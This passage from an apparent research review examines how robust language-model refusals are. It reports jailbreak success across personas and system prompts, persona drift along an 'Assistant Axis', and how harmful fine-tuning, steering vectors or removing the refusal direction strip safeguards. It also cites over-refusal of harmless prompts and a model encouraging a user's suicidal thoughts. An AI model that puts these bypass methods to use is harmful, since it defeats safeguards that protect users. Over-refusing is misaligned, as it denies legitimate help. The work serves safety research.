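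The spread of the barriers therefore matters as well as their average. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT had similar average barriers, 2.75 and 3.03, but their spreads were 1.89 and 0.69. Biroli's formula implies that more of Llama's prompts than Gemma's would fail in the first few attempts, but about 1.5% of Llama's would still hold after 1,000, compared with almost none of Gemma's. These results can't be used to rank the two models, because Biroli altered the prompts by different amounts for each.

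Safety training seems to raise the barriers unevenly. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the average barrier was 0.72 and the spread was 0.32. In the instruct version, the average was 4.40 and the spread was 1.76.

Earlier studies described repeated attempts with a fixed power law, in which each doubling of attempts reduces the share of unanswered prompts by the same factor. Biroli found that the factor changes. Doubling from two attempts to four reduced the share by about 7%, while doubling at several hundred attempts reduced it by about 75%. Other researchers reported that the decline becomes exponential after many attempts. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test prompts, because once only the hardest prompt is left unanswered, the curve describes that prompt alone.

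The trap model also extrapolates well. Biroli fitted it to at most 100 altered copies of each prompt and predicted the share of prompts that would survive up to 10,000 copies. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the best earlier formula.

The heights of the barriers are less reliable than their pattern. In a human check of replies from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, only 14% of those the main judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those a stricter judge flagged. The predictions worked about as well with stricter labels, but the barriers were higher. After 10,000 attempts, 39 of the 400 prompts had still produced no reply that both judges flagged as harmful.

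A formula that fits well does not prove that the model contains anything like a physical barrier, but there is some evidence in the model's activations for the variation between copies. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a probe on the activation at the end of each altered prompt explained 69% of the variation in how easily different copies of the same prompt succeeded. This activation occurs before the model has written any of its reply, so some of what looks like luck in repeated attempts is already visible in how the model processes the prompt.

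### Changing only the system prompt

A request can also get a different answer because of what comes before it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, define an operational state as the condition that earlier context puts a model in. They kept the text of each attack fixed, changed only the system prompt, and used greedy decoding to minimise chance variation. Each system prompt described one of five personalities (open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable or neurotic) and was not written to affect safety.

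One study tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Vicuna families with three attacks and 50 harmful requests. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the attack success rate above the model's default rate. The conscientious personality raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 2% to 58% under an attack that uses optimised text. The agreeable personality lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 54% to 2% under a different attack.

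Harmful requests without an attack never succeeded in any state, so the personalities did not bypass refusals by themselves. They did change how well attacks worked.

No personality made attacks consistently more or less successful. The conscientious one, which greatly increased the success of the optimised text against Llama-2-7B, made no difference to another attack on the same model. The wording of the description also mattered. In Llama-2-13B, the agreeable description lowered the success rate from the default 14% to 6%, but ten close paraphrases of it raised the rate to 18.4% on average. The ranking of the five personalities stayed the same when Park and colleagues paraphrased them all.

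Everyday roles had effects of a similar size. The researchers used the same optimised-text attack with 15 role prompts that people had shared online. The table shows the attack's success rates for some of these roles.

| System prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2% | 14% |
| Philosophy tutor | 24% | 64% |
| Creative writing coach | 86% | 48% |
| Data analyst | 74% | 12% |
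| Performance engineer | 20% | 4% |

All 15 roles made Llama-2-7B more vulnerable, while some made Llama-2-13B less so. A developer could hardly have predicted this from the roles themselves.

The largest effects may depend on the choice of requests. On two other collections of harmful requests, the optimised-text attack never succeeded against Llama-2-7B under any personality. Against Llama-3.1-8B, its success rate still varied widely by personality, from 69% to 97% on one collection and from 60% to 90% on the other.

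### A refusal-related axis

Park and colleagues also looked for these states in the activations of Llama-2-13B. They trained a probe on activations at the last token before the reply to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, and used the probe's weights as a "refusal-related" axis. Attacks succeeded more often in states whose average activation lay further towards the success end of this axis (r = 0.94).

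Part of this correlation arises because the probe was trained on the same six states, and the states with more successes supplied more of the examples it was trained to score highly. The 15 everyday roles are a better test because their system prompts were new to the probe. Across those roles the correlation was 0.61, so position on the axis accounted for about 37% of the variation in success rates.

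The researchers say they found this relationship "without establishing a causal role" for the axis. Establishing one would take a steering experiment. The axis may also reflect the style of the system prompts, because the probe did better when its training and test prompts came from the same collection.

### The Assistant Axis

Personality descriptions and roles change the character a model plays. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped such characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and asked the same 240 questions in every role. They then averaged the activations over each role's replies to get one vector per role. They call the space these vectors occupy "persona space".

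They then compared the roles with the model's ordinary behaviour as an assistant:

Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean activation over the roles

This is a difference in means, like the refusal direction, and it is close to the direction along which the roles differ most. Consultants and reviewers lie near one end of that direction, and ghosts and bards lie near the other. The default assistant is almost at the edge of the consultants' end.

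Lu and colleagues used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign a harmful persona to test whether the Assistant Axis affects safety. The models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when asked the harmful question alone. Steering the models towards the assistant end of the axis significantly reduced harmful answers. Refusals increased only slightly in some models, because a steered model usually engaged with the question but answered harmlessly. The axis therefore doesn't act like the refusal direction, which makes models decline.

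It is also a broader measure than the harm signal in studies of roleplay jailbreaks, because it counts any departure from the assistant character, including harmless ones.

### Drift in long conversations

A model can move along this axis without anyone trying to jailbreak it. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end during coding and most writing tasks. They drifted well away from it when the user talked about emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them about their own nature. This happened in all three tested models, whichever language model played the user.

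A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message rather than on a slow build-up over the conversation. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Conversations about feelings or AI consciousness seem to keep a model away from the assistant end largely because the user keeps sending messages that put it there.

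Harmful answers are moderately more likely when the model is further from the assistant end. In another experiment, the first turn assigned a role and asked an unrelated question, and the second turn asked something harmful. The model's position in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at r = 0.39 to 0.52. When the first reply was near the assistant end, the second was very rarely harmful. Further away, the result depended on the character. For example, a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel, although both are at similar distances from the assistant.

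Models' behaviour during coding may be less stable than these experiments suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations as coding agents in long sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Drift varied widely even between models from the same company, and summarising the earlier part of a session to save space did not reliably reset it. The drift was mainly in how the models described themselves and in their style, so it does not show that refusals weakened.

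### What "loosely tethers" means

Lu and colleagues conclude that training steers models towards a region of persona space but "only loosely tethers them to it". The base version of Gemma 2 27B already had almost the same main directions of variation between characters as the trained version. Training seems to have chosen a starting point among the characters, without removing the others or making them hard to reach. An ordinary conversation can move the model away from that point.

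A jailbroken model can still refuse a request later in the same conversation. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen 3 32B play a broker who helps with insider trading, and it answered several unethical questions. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, and the model's activations returned to the assistant range. In half of the runs, it then refused a question about obtaining a fake passport.

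For the refusal region, this means the prompt x in B(x) has to include everything before the request. The same question can lie inside the region at the start of a conversation and outside it ten turns later. The evidence is limited because the users were simulated, none of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and a straight line may be too simple to describe a character.

### Activation capping

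Steering constantly towards the assistant end could damage a model's other abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when a model moves too far away. If v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest position allowed, then

h′ = h + max(τ − h·v, 0) × v

Despite its name, the "cap" is a minimum value for h·v. If τ = 5, an activation with h·v = 7 stays as it is, while one with h·v = 3 moves by 2 along the axis to reach 5.

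They set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded across all roles and ordinary replies, which is close to the default assistant's average. Capping only one layer wasn't useful, so they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B.

Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the work puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Both figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers and threshold based on results from these same tests. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded at least 65% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave harmful answers in at least a quarter of cases.

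Capping helped in long conversations too. In one, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama 3.3 70B, which eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people.

A threshold that works in English may not work in other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, compared with 0.969 between two separate computations of the English axis.

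The English axis still worked for steering. In nine languages, steering away from the assistant end with the language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers than steering with the English axis. The threshold was a bigger problem because, in all 30 other languages, the model's normal state as an assistant lay below the English minimum. Capping would therefore alter its ordinary replies as well as those that had drifted. The languages with the least text online were generally furthest below the minimum.

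## How much disturbance to activations or weights does refusal survive?

Researchers can change a model's activations or weights directly, in ways that text alone cannot, and measure how large a change refusal survives. That size depends mostly on whether they choose the direction of the change or draw it at random. Refusals usually survive large random changes to the weights, but training on ten harmful examples can remove most refusals while changing the weights much less.

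### Random and chosen directions

Geometry explains much of this difference. To reach a flat boundary in d dimensions, a step in a random direction typically has to be about √d times as long as a step aimed straight at it, because the cosine between the two directions is typically about 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, the factor is about 64.

The cosine varies from one random direction to the next, roughly following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/64. The chance that a random step crosses the boundary is then

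P = 1 − Φ(64r / L)

where r is the distance to the boundary, L is the length of the step and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Length of the random step | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|
| 16r | 0.003% |
| 32r | 2.3% |
| 64r | 16% |
| 128r | 31% |

Random steps 16 times as long as the shortest step that ends a refusal would end it about once in 32,000 attempts. The factor, which is the square root of the number of dimensions, is 64 for these activations and about 84,000 for the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters.

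These figures assume a flat boundary. Suppose instead that the refusal region is a ball of radius 100 and the activation lies 1 inside its edge, so 99 from the centre. A step at right angles to the shortest way out reaches the edge at a length L where

99² + L² = 100², so L = 14.1

Nearly all random steps are close to this right angle, so they need a length of about 14 instead of 64 to cross the boundary. If the boundary curves the other way, so that the model complies inside the ball and refuses outside it, a sideways step leads away from the ball, and almost no random step of any length reaches it. The shortest distance to the boundary is 1 in all three cases, so resistance to noise depends on the boundary's shape as well as its distance, although the boundary has to curve in many dimensions for its shape to matter much.

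### The safety basin

Peng, Chen, Hull and Chau introduced the safety basin in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). They studied four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one each from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families. For each model, they drew a random direction in weight space and scaled it in each layer to the length of that layer's weights. They then added α times this direction to the model's weights, so at α = 0.1 the change in each layer is a tenth as long as the layer's weights. At each value of α, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted the refusals by keyword matching.

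In all four models, the attack success rate stayed near its original level around α = 0 and then rose almost like a step. To summarise this in one number, Peng and colleagues defined the VISAGE score:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate in %), for random α between −0.5 and 0.5

The average leaves out any point where the attack success rate is 100%. If the rates at five points are 0%, 0%, 10%, 60% and 100%, the score is (100 + 100 + 90 + 40)/4 = 82.5. Including the last point would lower it to 66. The score therefore measures the basin's depth better than its width, and Peng and colleagues suggest measuring width separately in future work.

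The score also depends on the system prompt, so the basin can be deeper or shallower for the same weights. Llama2-7B-chat scored 85.3 with its default system prompt and 80.7 without it, but Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 fell from 74.1 to 20.8 when its system prompt was removed.

Random noise can even restore refusals. Peng and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts that other researchers had built for Llama2-7B-chat, and four still worked. They then found slightly altered versions of the model that resisted these prompts much better. These jailbreaks may put the model only just outside the refusal region, though four prompts is a very small sample.

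### Why a little fine-tuning can undo refusal

When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B-chat on ten harmful examples, its attack success rate on 520 requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. In Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which had a lower VISAGE score, it rose from 2.5% to 89.2%. The model with the lower score did end up less safe, but the difference after training was small, and Vicuna was less safe to begin with.

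The content of the training mattered more than the amount. Models trained on 100 harmful examples answered more than 95% of the requests. Models trained on a mix of those examples and 100 safe ones stayed about as safe as before, even though they were trained for twice as many passes through the data.

Yang and colleagues found that the basin's width depends on direction. They defined the alignment direction as the weights of the safety-trained model minus those of the model without safety training. Safety survived large changes along this direction, but fell quickly along the directions in which harmful fine-tuning moves the weights. They call the result a "narrow safety basin". Safety must eventually fail along the alignment direction too, because subtracting the full difference from the safety-trained model gives back the model without safety training.

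In Llama-2-7B, they also found that the changes from harmful fine-tuning had an average cosine of 0.0006 with the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They conclude that harmful changes lie mainly at right angles to the alignment direction. But random directions are also almost at right angles to it, and refusals survive large steps along them, so the angle can't be what makes a direction harmful.

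In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every weight in the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B. The average safety score stayed at 0.9 or more out of 1. Over 7 billion weights, this noise has a total length of about 251 (0.003 × √(7 billion)). The table compares the noise with other changes to the same model.

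| Change to the weights | Length |
|---|---|
| Random noise that safety survives | 251 |
| Further official training for very long texts | 152 |
| Difference from the base model | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions | 0.25 to 3.1 |
| Brief fine-tuning on harmful requests | 0.071 |

The base model, which has had no safety training, is about a tenth as far from the safety-trained model as the noisy models that still refuse. The brief harmful fine-tuning moved the weights about 1/3,500 as far as the noise did. Chen and colleagues do not report a refusal rate for that run, but they found that safety collapses rapidly as the weights move in the direction of such training, while other abilities remain. When they searched for the most damaging direction, every ability they tested failed at the smallest step they tried.

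Refusals can therefore have a wide basin and still be removed by a little training, because the width is measured in random directions and training does not move the weights at random. Fine-tuning need not find the worst direction either. Its path was 3,500 times shorter than the noise, but if the boundary were flat, the shortest path could be up to 84,000 times shorter.

The two groups use "basin" differently. Chen and colleagues compare only lengths, so they count all the fine-tuned models in the table as inside the basin. By their definition, a model can be inside the basin even if it no longer refuses. Peng and colleagues measure the attack success rate along the training path, so they say that harmful fine-tuning moves a model out of the basin.

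Direction also matters when the training data contain no harmful requests. Chen and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in the directions that training on two sets of programming examples would push them, one set with hidden security flaws and one without. The safety basin was much narrower in the direction of the flawed code, but the model kept its general knowledge about equally well in both directions.

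Ponkshe and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which freezing the weights that matter most to safety during fine-tuning failed to keep models safe. One possible reason is that freezing some weights barely increases the change needed in the others. If the smallest weight change that crosses a flat boundary is spread evenly over all the weights, freezing a tenth of them makes the smallest change that can still cross it only 1/√0.9 ≈ 1.05 times as large.

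### How sharp the edge is

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, adopt Peng and colleagues' description of a basin with sharp edges at which safety collapses abruptly. They infer that a single large update could carry a model across the edge, while many small ones might keep it inside. But their own measurements after harmless fine-tuning show safety declining more gradually.

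Two models were trained on 3,000 examples from a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions. The examples were chosen either at random or for having the largest gradients, meaning that training on them changes the weights most.

| Model | Training examples | VISAGE | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% |
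| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 48.9 | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients were often classification tasks or questions with very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, which conflicted with the models' tendency to produce long answers. The content of the examples was not especially sensitive.

A model can answer 12.7% of harmful requests because each request has its own boundary in weight space, rather than all requests sharing one sharp edge. A change to the weights can therefore move the model across some boundaries but not others.

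Some of the sharpness also comes from the scoring. Chen and colleagues found abrupt edges when they marked finished answers as right or wrong, but a smooth decline when they used the probabilities the model gave to particular texts. Mathematics, general knowledge and programming also had basins under right-or-wrong scoring. In Qwen2.5-7B, the programming score fell from 0.74 to 0 as the noise per weight increased from 0.004 to 0.006. The basin shape seems to appear wherever a test has only two outcomes, although Peng and colleagues had concluded that it was unique to safety.

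### Random changes to activations

Removing a random direction from a model's activations has little effect on refusal. In a model with 320 billion parameters, it left the refusal rate at 98.7%, while removing the refusal direction reduced the rate to 32.0%, according to *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026).

This is a mild disturbance, however, because an activation typically extends only about 1/64 of its length along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) ran a harsher test by adding long random vectors to the activations. The vectors were 75% as long as an average activation in Llama3.1-8B and 50% as long in Qwen2.5-7B. They combined 1,000 of these vectors with 100 harmful prompts that the models always refused without steering. Llama gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time and Qwen 3.8%. Llama's score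 on a broad knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point, so the steering did little damage to its general knowledge.

If the boundary were flat, the formula for random steps would give a rough estimate of the distance to it, r. A 4.6% chance of crossing means that 64r/L = 1.69, where L is the length of the added vector, so r is about 2.6% of L, or 2% of the length of an average Llama activation. A step in the best direction could then be nearly 40 times shorter than the random ones and still reach the boundary. The estimate is rough because distances vary between prompts. Large vectors also weaken the signals already present, because later layers rescale each activation before using it. Adding a perpendicular vector 75% as long as the activation makes every such signal about a fifth weaker.

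Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder. The features' average success rate was again 4.6%, and 817 of them led to a harmful answer on at least one prompt. A low average rate can produce a count this high. If every feature had an independent 4.6% chance of success on each of 100 prompts, about 99% of them would succeed at least once. The most effective features represented harmless ideas, such as brand identity and verbs that express possibility, and even the strongest worked on only 35 prompts.

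They argue that these features do not work by opposing the refusal direction, because their cosines with it are close to zero. But a cosine that small doesn't rule this out, since about 0.03 would be enough to cross a flat boundary in the rough calculation above. The differences between prompts are better evidence. If all harmful prompts shared one flat boundary, a vector that worked on a difficult prompt should also work on easier ones. But success on one category of harm was a poor predictor of success on another, so different prompts seem to have boundaries that face in different directions.

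Counting harmful answers misses changes that bring a refusal close to failing without changing the reply. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) therefore measures how improbable the original reply becomes after a shift in the activations:

sensitivity score = −log P(original reply, given the shifted activations)

If the probability of a refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the score rises from 0.11 to 0.51, although greedy decoding might still produce the same refusal. The study uses this score to find vulnerable directions and reports that small shifts along them can trigger unsafe replies.

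### Steering for unrelated traits

Developers may steer a model for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They computed each vector by comparing activations on paired answers with and without the trait, then added it to six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families.

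Steering usually changed the attack success rate on plain harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak templates, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. The self-awareness vector had one of the largest effects, raising the success rate of plain harmful requests to Qwen2.5-14B from 4% to 42%. With a simple jailbreak added, the rate reached 80%.

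Li and colleagues then compared each vector with the refusal direction. In five of the six models, vectors that pointed away from refusal raised the attack success rate, and vectors that pointed towards it lowered the rate. To test whether this overlap caused the effect, they removed the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction before steering with it. The table shows the correlation for one type of jailbreak and, across all the conditions they tested, how much the removal reduced the average change in attack success rate.

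| Model | Correlation between overlap with refusal and effect on attacks | Reduction in the effect after removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.15 | 10.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.93 | 24.6% |
| Gemma-7B | −0.93 | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.92 | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.95 | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.94 | 19.1% |

The overlap predicts the effect very well in the five larger models but seems to cause only a modest part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the remaining vector may still act on other refusal directions, or that later layers may recreate the removed part. The measure may also hide some of the improvement. It averages the sizes of changes regardless of sign, so random variation between tests counts as an effect both before and after the removal.

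Steering also affected how often models refused harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector reduced these refusals, while a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points towards refusal, increased them sharply. A vector can therefore appear to make a model safer when it only makes the model refuse more often, whether or not the request is harmful.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering vectors computed from harmless data, to make a model more compliant or to make it write in JSON format, substantially increased the success of jailbreaks. The vectors made refusal words less likely at the start of the reply and moved the activations of harmful prompts closer to those of harmless ones.

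### What a certificate guarantees

Experiments can find changes that break refusals, but they can't prove that none exist. A certificate is a proof that no change of a given kind, up to a given size, can push a measured property below a stated level.

Chen and colleagues derive a certificate for changes to the weights from a method called randomised smoothing. Before the model answers, one adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Let p be the average safety score of these noisy models, on a scale from 0 to 1. If fine-tuning then moves the original weights by a distance D in any direction, the new average is at least

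Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. The noisy models form a cloud around the original weights. If D is much smaller than σ, the cloud after fine-tuning overlaps almost completely with the cloud before it, so the average can't change much. The formula allows for the worst case, in which all the unsafe models lie beyond a flat boundary and fine-tuning heads straight for it.

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, which makes Φ⁻¹(p) about 1.28. The guaranteed score is then 0.83 for a change of length 0.001, 0.61 for 0.003 and 0.02 for 0.01. They give the size of the guaranteed region as 0.01, but the guaranteed score at that distance is almost zero. Even a region of that size would not cover the brief harmful fine-tuning, which moved the weights by 0.071, about seven times as far.

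The guaranteed region is so small because the proof has to cover changes in every direction. Noise of size σ per weight has a total length of σ√d, but the certificate is useful only up to a distance of about σ. The distance guaranteed for all changes is therefore again smaller than the length of the random noise by a factor of about √d, or 84,000 for this model. Refusals may well survive changes outside the region, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

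The guarantee also applies only to the average of the noisy models, not to the original model without noise. Since p is an average over many requests, a high guaranteed score does not guarantee any particular refusal. Chen and colleagues estimate p from random samples, using a 99% confidence level.

Prompts are harder to certify because tokens change in jumps. Chen and colleagues consider full certification over tokens intractable and offer an approximation instead. When an edit replaces some tokens with others, they treat the change in the tokens' starting vectors as if it were a change in the weights:

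D = √(sum of squared distances between the old and new starting vectors)

With σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed score falls below 0.5 once D exceeds 0.0038. Some replacements change very little, such as swapping a word's token for the version with a leading space, but Chen and colleagues note that only a small fraction of possible replacements are like this. The approximation also fails when an edit greatly changes the number of tokens or splits words differently, as random capital letters can. The guarantee does not cover roleplay wrappers or added strings of optimised text, because they are much larger edits.

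## Can training make refusals harder to cross?

Certificates do not yet cover the edits that jailbreaks make, but developers can still try to train models so that refusals fail less often. Each training method is based on a claim about why refusals fail. For example, if refusals are easy to remove because they all begin the same way, varying their openings should make them harder to remove. The results of training are therefore also evidence about why refusals fail, unless the model has simply started refusing more requests of every kind.

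### What a larger refusal region costs

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. López-Ávila and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation. One trained version refused 84.75% of such requests, up from 9.47%. Its share of unsafe replies to three general collections of harmful requests also fell, from 26.26% to 0.14%, although the training data covered only politics.

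After training, the same model refused 74% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2% before. These prompts are harmless but contain words or topics that people associate with harm, as in a question about how to kill a frozen program. The refusal region had grown to include many harmless requests as well as the harmful ones they resemble.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones that look similar. At these rates, the training would prevent about 261 unsafe replies and cause 720 more wrongful refusals. XSTest contains only difficult cases, so a model that refuses most of them may still answer nearly all everyday questions. But people who ask about medicine, security or crime for good reasons would get more refusals.

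### Varying how refusals begin

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that one direction can control refusals partly because so many refusals begin with the same words. In supervised fine-tuning, the first token r of a refusal pushes the last layer's activation by an amount proportional to

w_r − (average of w over all tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities)

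where w is the vector that the model's final step uses to score a token. If every refusal begins with the same token, every push contains the same w_r, and the changes build up along one direction.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank of a set of vectors:

stable rank = total squared length of the vectors / the largest share of that total along any one direction

Here "share" means an amount of squared length. The stable rank is 1 if all the vectors lie on one line, and 4 if they are spread evenly over four perpendicular directions.

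The first tokens of the training refusals have a stable rank of their own. One can write each as a vector with a 1 for the correct token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. These vectors have length 1, and the vectors for different tokens are perpendicular. For N refusals, the total squared length is therefore N. The direction with the largest share is that of the most common token, which accounts for N × f, where f is its frequency. This gives Labunets's lemma:

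stable rank of the first-token targets = N / (N × f) = 1 / f

The stable rank is 1 if all refusals share one opening and 4 if they are split equally among four. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the refusals, the stable rank is 1.4, so a few rare alternatives raise it very little. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% of its refusals with the same phrase. A training set that uniform would have a stable rank of at most 1.03.

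Labunets tested the idea on OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. In sets of 60 refused prompts, the differences between each prompt's activation and the harmless average were concentrated in a few directions, with a stable rank of about 1 to 3. The activation changes caused by training on the refusals' first tokens were about equally concentrated. At layer 7 of 16, the main direction of these changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, so the first tokens seem to explain part of the refusal direction.

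The next experiment kept the model's weights fixed and paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals that used 1 to 16 different openings. More openings raised the stable rank of the training gradients, which roughly doubled between the last layer and layer 7. Varied wording can therefore affect the middle layers, where removing the refusal direction worked best.

Only the final experiment trained the model on different refusal openings. Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions, which the model normally answered, with sets of refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Labunets then trained a separate copy of the model on each set until it refused at least 60% of the questions. Removing one direction stopped fewer refusals in the copies trained on more varied openings.

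This supports the proposed mechanism in one small model. But the attack removed only one direction, and other researchers have suppressed refusals more effectively by removing several. Varied openings might only increase the number of directions an attacker has to remove. The derivation covers only the first token under supervised training. The experiment can't measure over-refusal because it deliberately trained the model to refuse harmless questions.

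### Spreading refusal over more attention heads

Refusals may also be concentrated in a few attention heads. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored each head by the size of its output along the refusal direction, then switched off the highest-scoring heads. With 50 of its 1,024 heads off, Llama-3-8B began to give detailed harmful answers to requests it had refused.

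"A few" therefore means about 5% of the heads, which is compatible with earlier findings that removing a single head rarely matters. When about 200 heads were turned off, replies became very short or incoherent. The score also doesn't distinguish heads that push towards refusal from heads that push away from it, so some of the highest-scoring heads may oppose refusal.

Jailbreak prompts lowered the combined score of the eight most important attention heads in Llama-2-7B. Different attacks affected different heads, and one attack raised the score of one head while reducing another's almost to zero. If refusals depend on a small group of heads, an attack only has to weaken that group.

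Huang and colleagues trained the models with dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random, so that refusals would rely on more attention heads. For each harmful example, every head had a 50% chance of being off. If a refusal depended on four particular heads, all four would be active only one time in 16, so the model had to learn to refuse with other heads as well. They trained on 256 harmful instructions paired with the models' own replies, and on ordinary instructions without dropout to preserve other abilities.

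The table shows the range of success rates for four attacks that use optimised text. It also shows the share of harmless prompts refused on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a newer and larger test than XSTest.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38–100% | 0–0.7% | 79.08% | 81.05% |
| Llama-3-8B | 74–100% | 0–1.3% | 62.62% | 60.20% |
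| Qwen-7B | 81–100% | 0–2% | 54.28% | 54.21% |
| Qwen2-7B | 75–100% | 0.7–21% | 14.50% | 13.26% |

Over-refusal hardly changed, so the models did not become safer by refusing more harmless prompts. But three of the models already refused more than half of these prompts, and the training did not correct that.

After training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers switched off heads, which is direct evidence that refusals no longer depended on such a small group of them. It is less clear that this change stopped the jailbreaks. The main comparison is with the original models, which had not been trained on the extra safety examples, so some of the improvement could come from those examples rather than dropout.

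### Linking harm recognition to refusal

If some jailbreaks work because the model detects harm but doesn't refuse, training could try to make the two signals rise together. This is the aim of HARC, the method that Chua and colleagues developed after measuring both signals in different jailbreaks. On harmful prompts, it minimises

loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities of the model's activations to the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is the level that both should reach. Suppose m = 0.5, and a persona jailbreak gives p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1. The loss is then 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal alone. On harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive value of either signal.

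The harm signal sometimes appears only in the reply, so HARC also applies the same kind of loss to the average activation over the reply's first 32 tokens. Two further loss terms train the model to write refusals and keep its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

The formula doesn't make one signal depend on the other, so a model could learn to raise each separately. Chua and colleagues say that the coupling comes about indirectly, as they repeatedly recompute the directions during training. There is some evidence of this coupling, since the harmfulness and refusal directions became much more alike in the trained layers (25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B) and stayed more alike in later layers. Earlier layers barely changed.

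HARC reduced the attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B, averaged over four attacks. The trained models also over-refused less than the original models. But ordinary refusal training was about as effective against repeated rewriting, so the attack results alone don't show that coupling caused the improvement.

Coupling could also make successful attacks harder to detect. If an attack can only suppress refusal by suppressing the harm signal too, a detector such as Latent Guard would have less of that signal to use.

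### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, argue that fine-tuning moves safe behaviour to less influential parts of weight space without erasing it. If so, a small, well-chosen change to the weights should restore refusals.

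Their main evidence is a comparison of losses before and after fine-tuning. A higher loss means the model assigns the text a lower probability. Across six models, the losses before and after fine-tuning correlated at between 0.77 and 0.995 on harmful examples, but at no more than 0.55 on ordinary ones.

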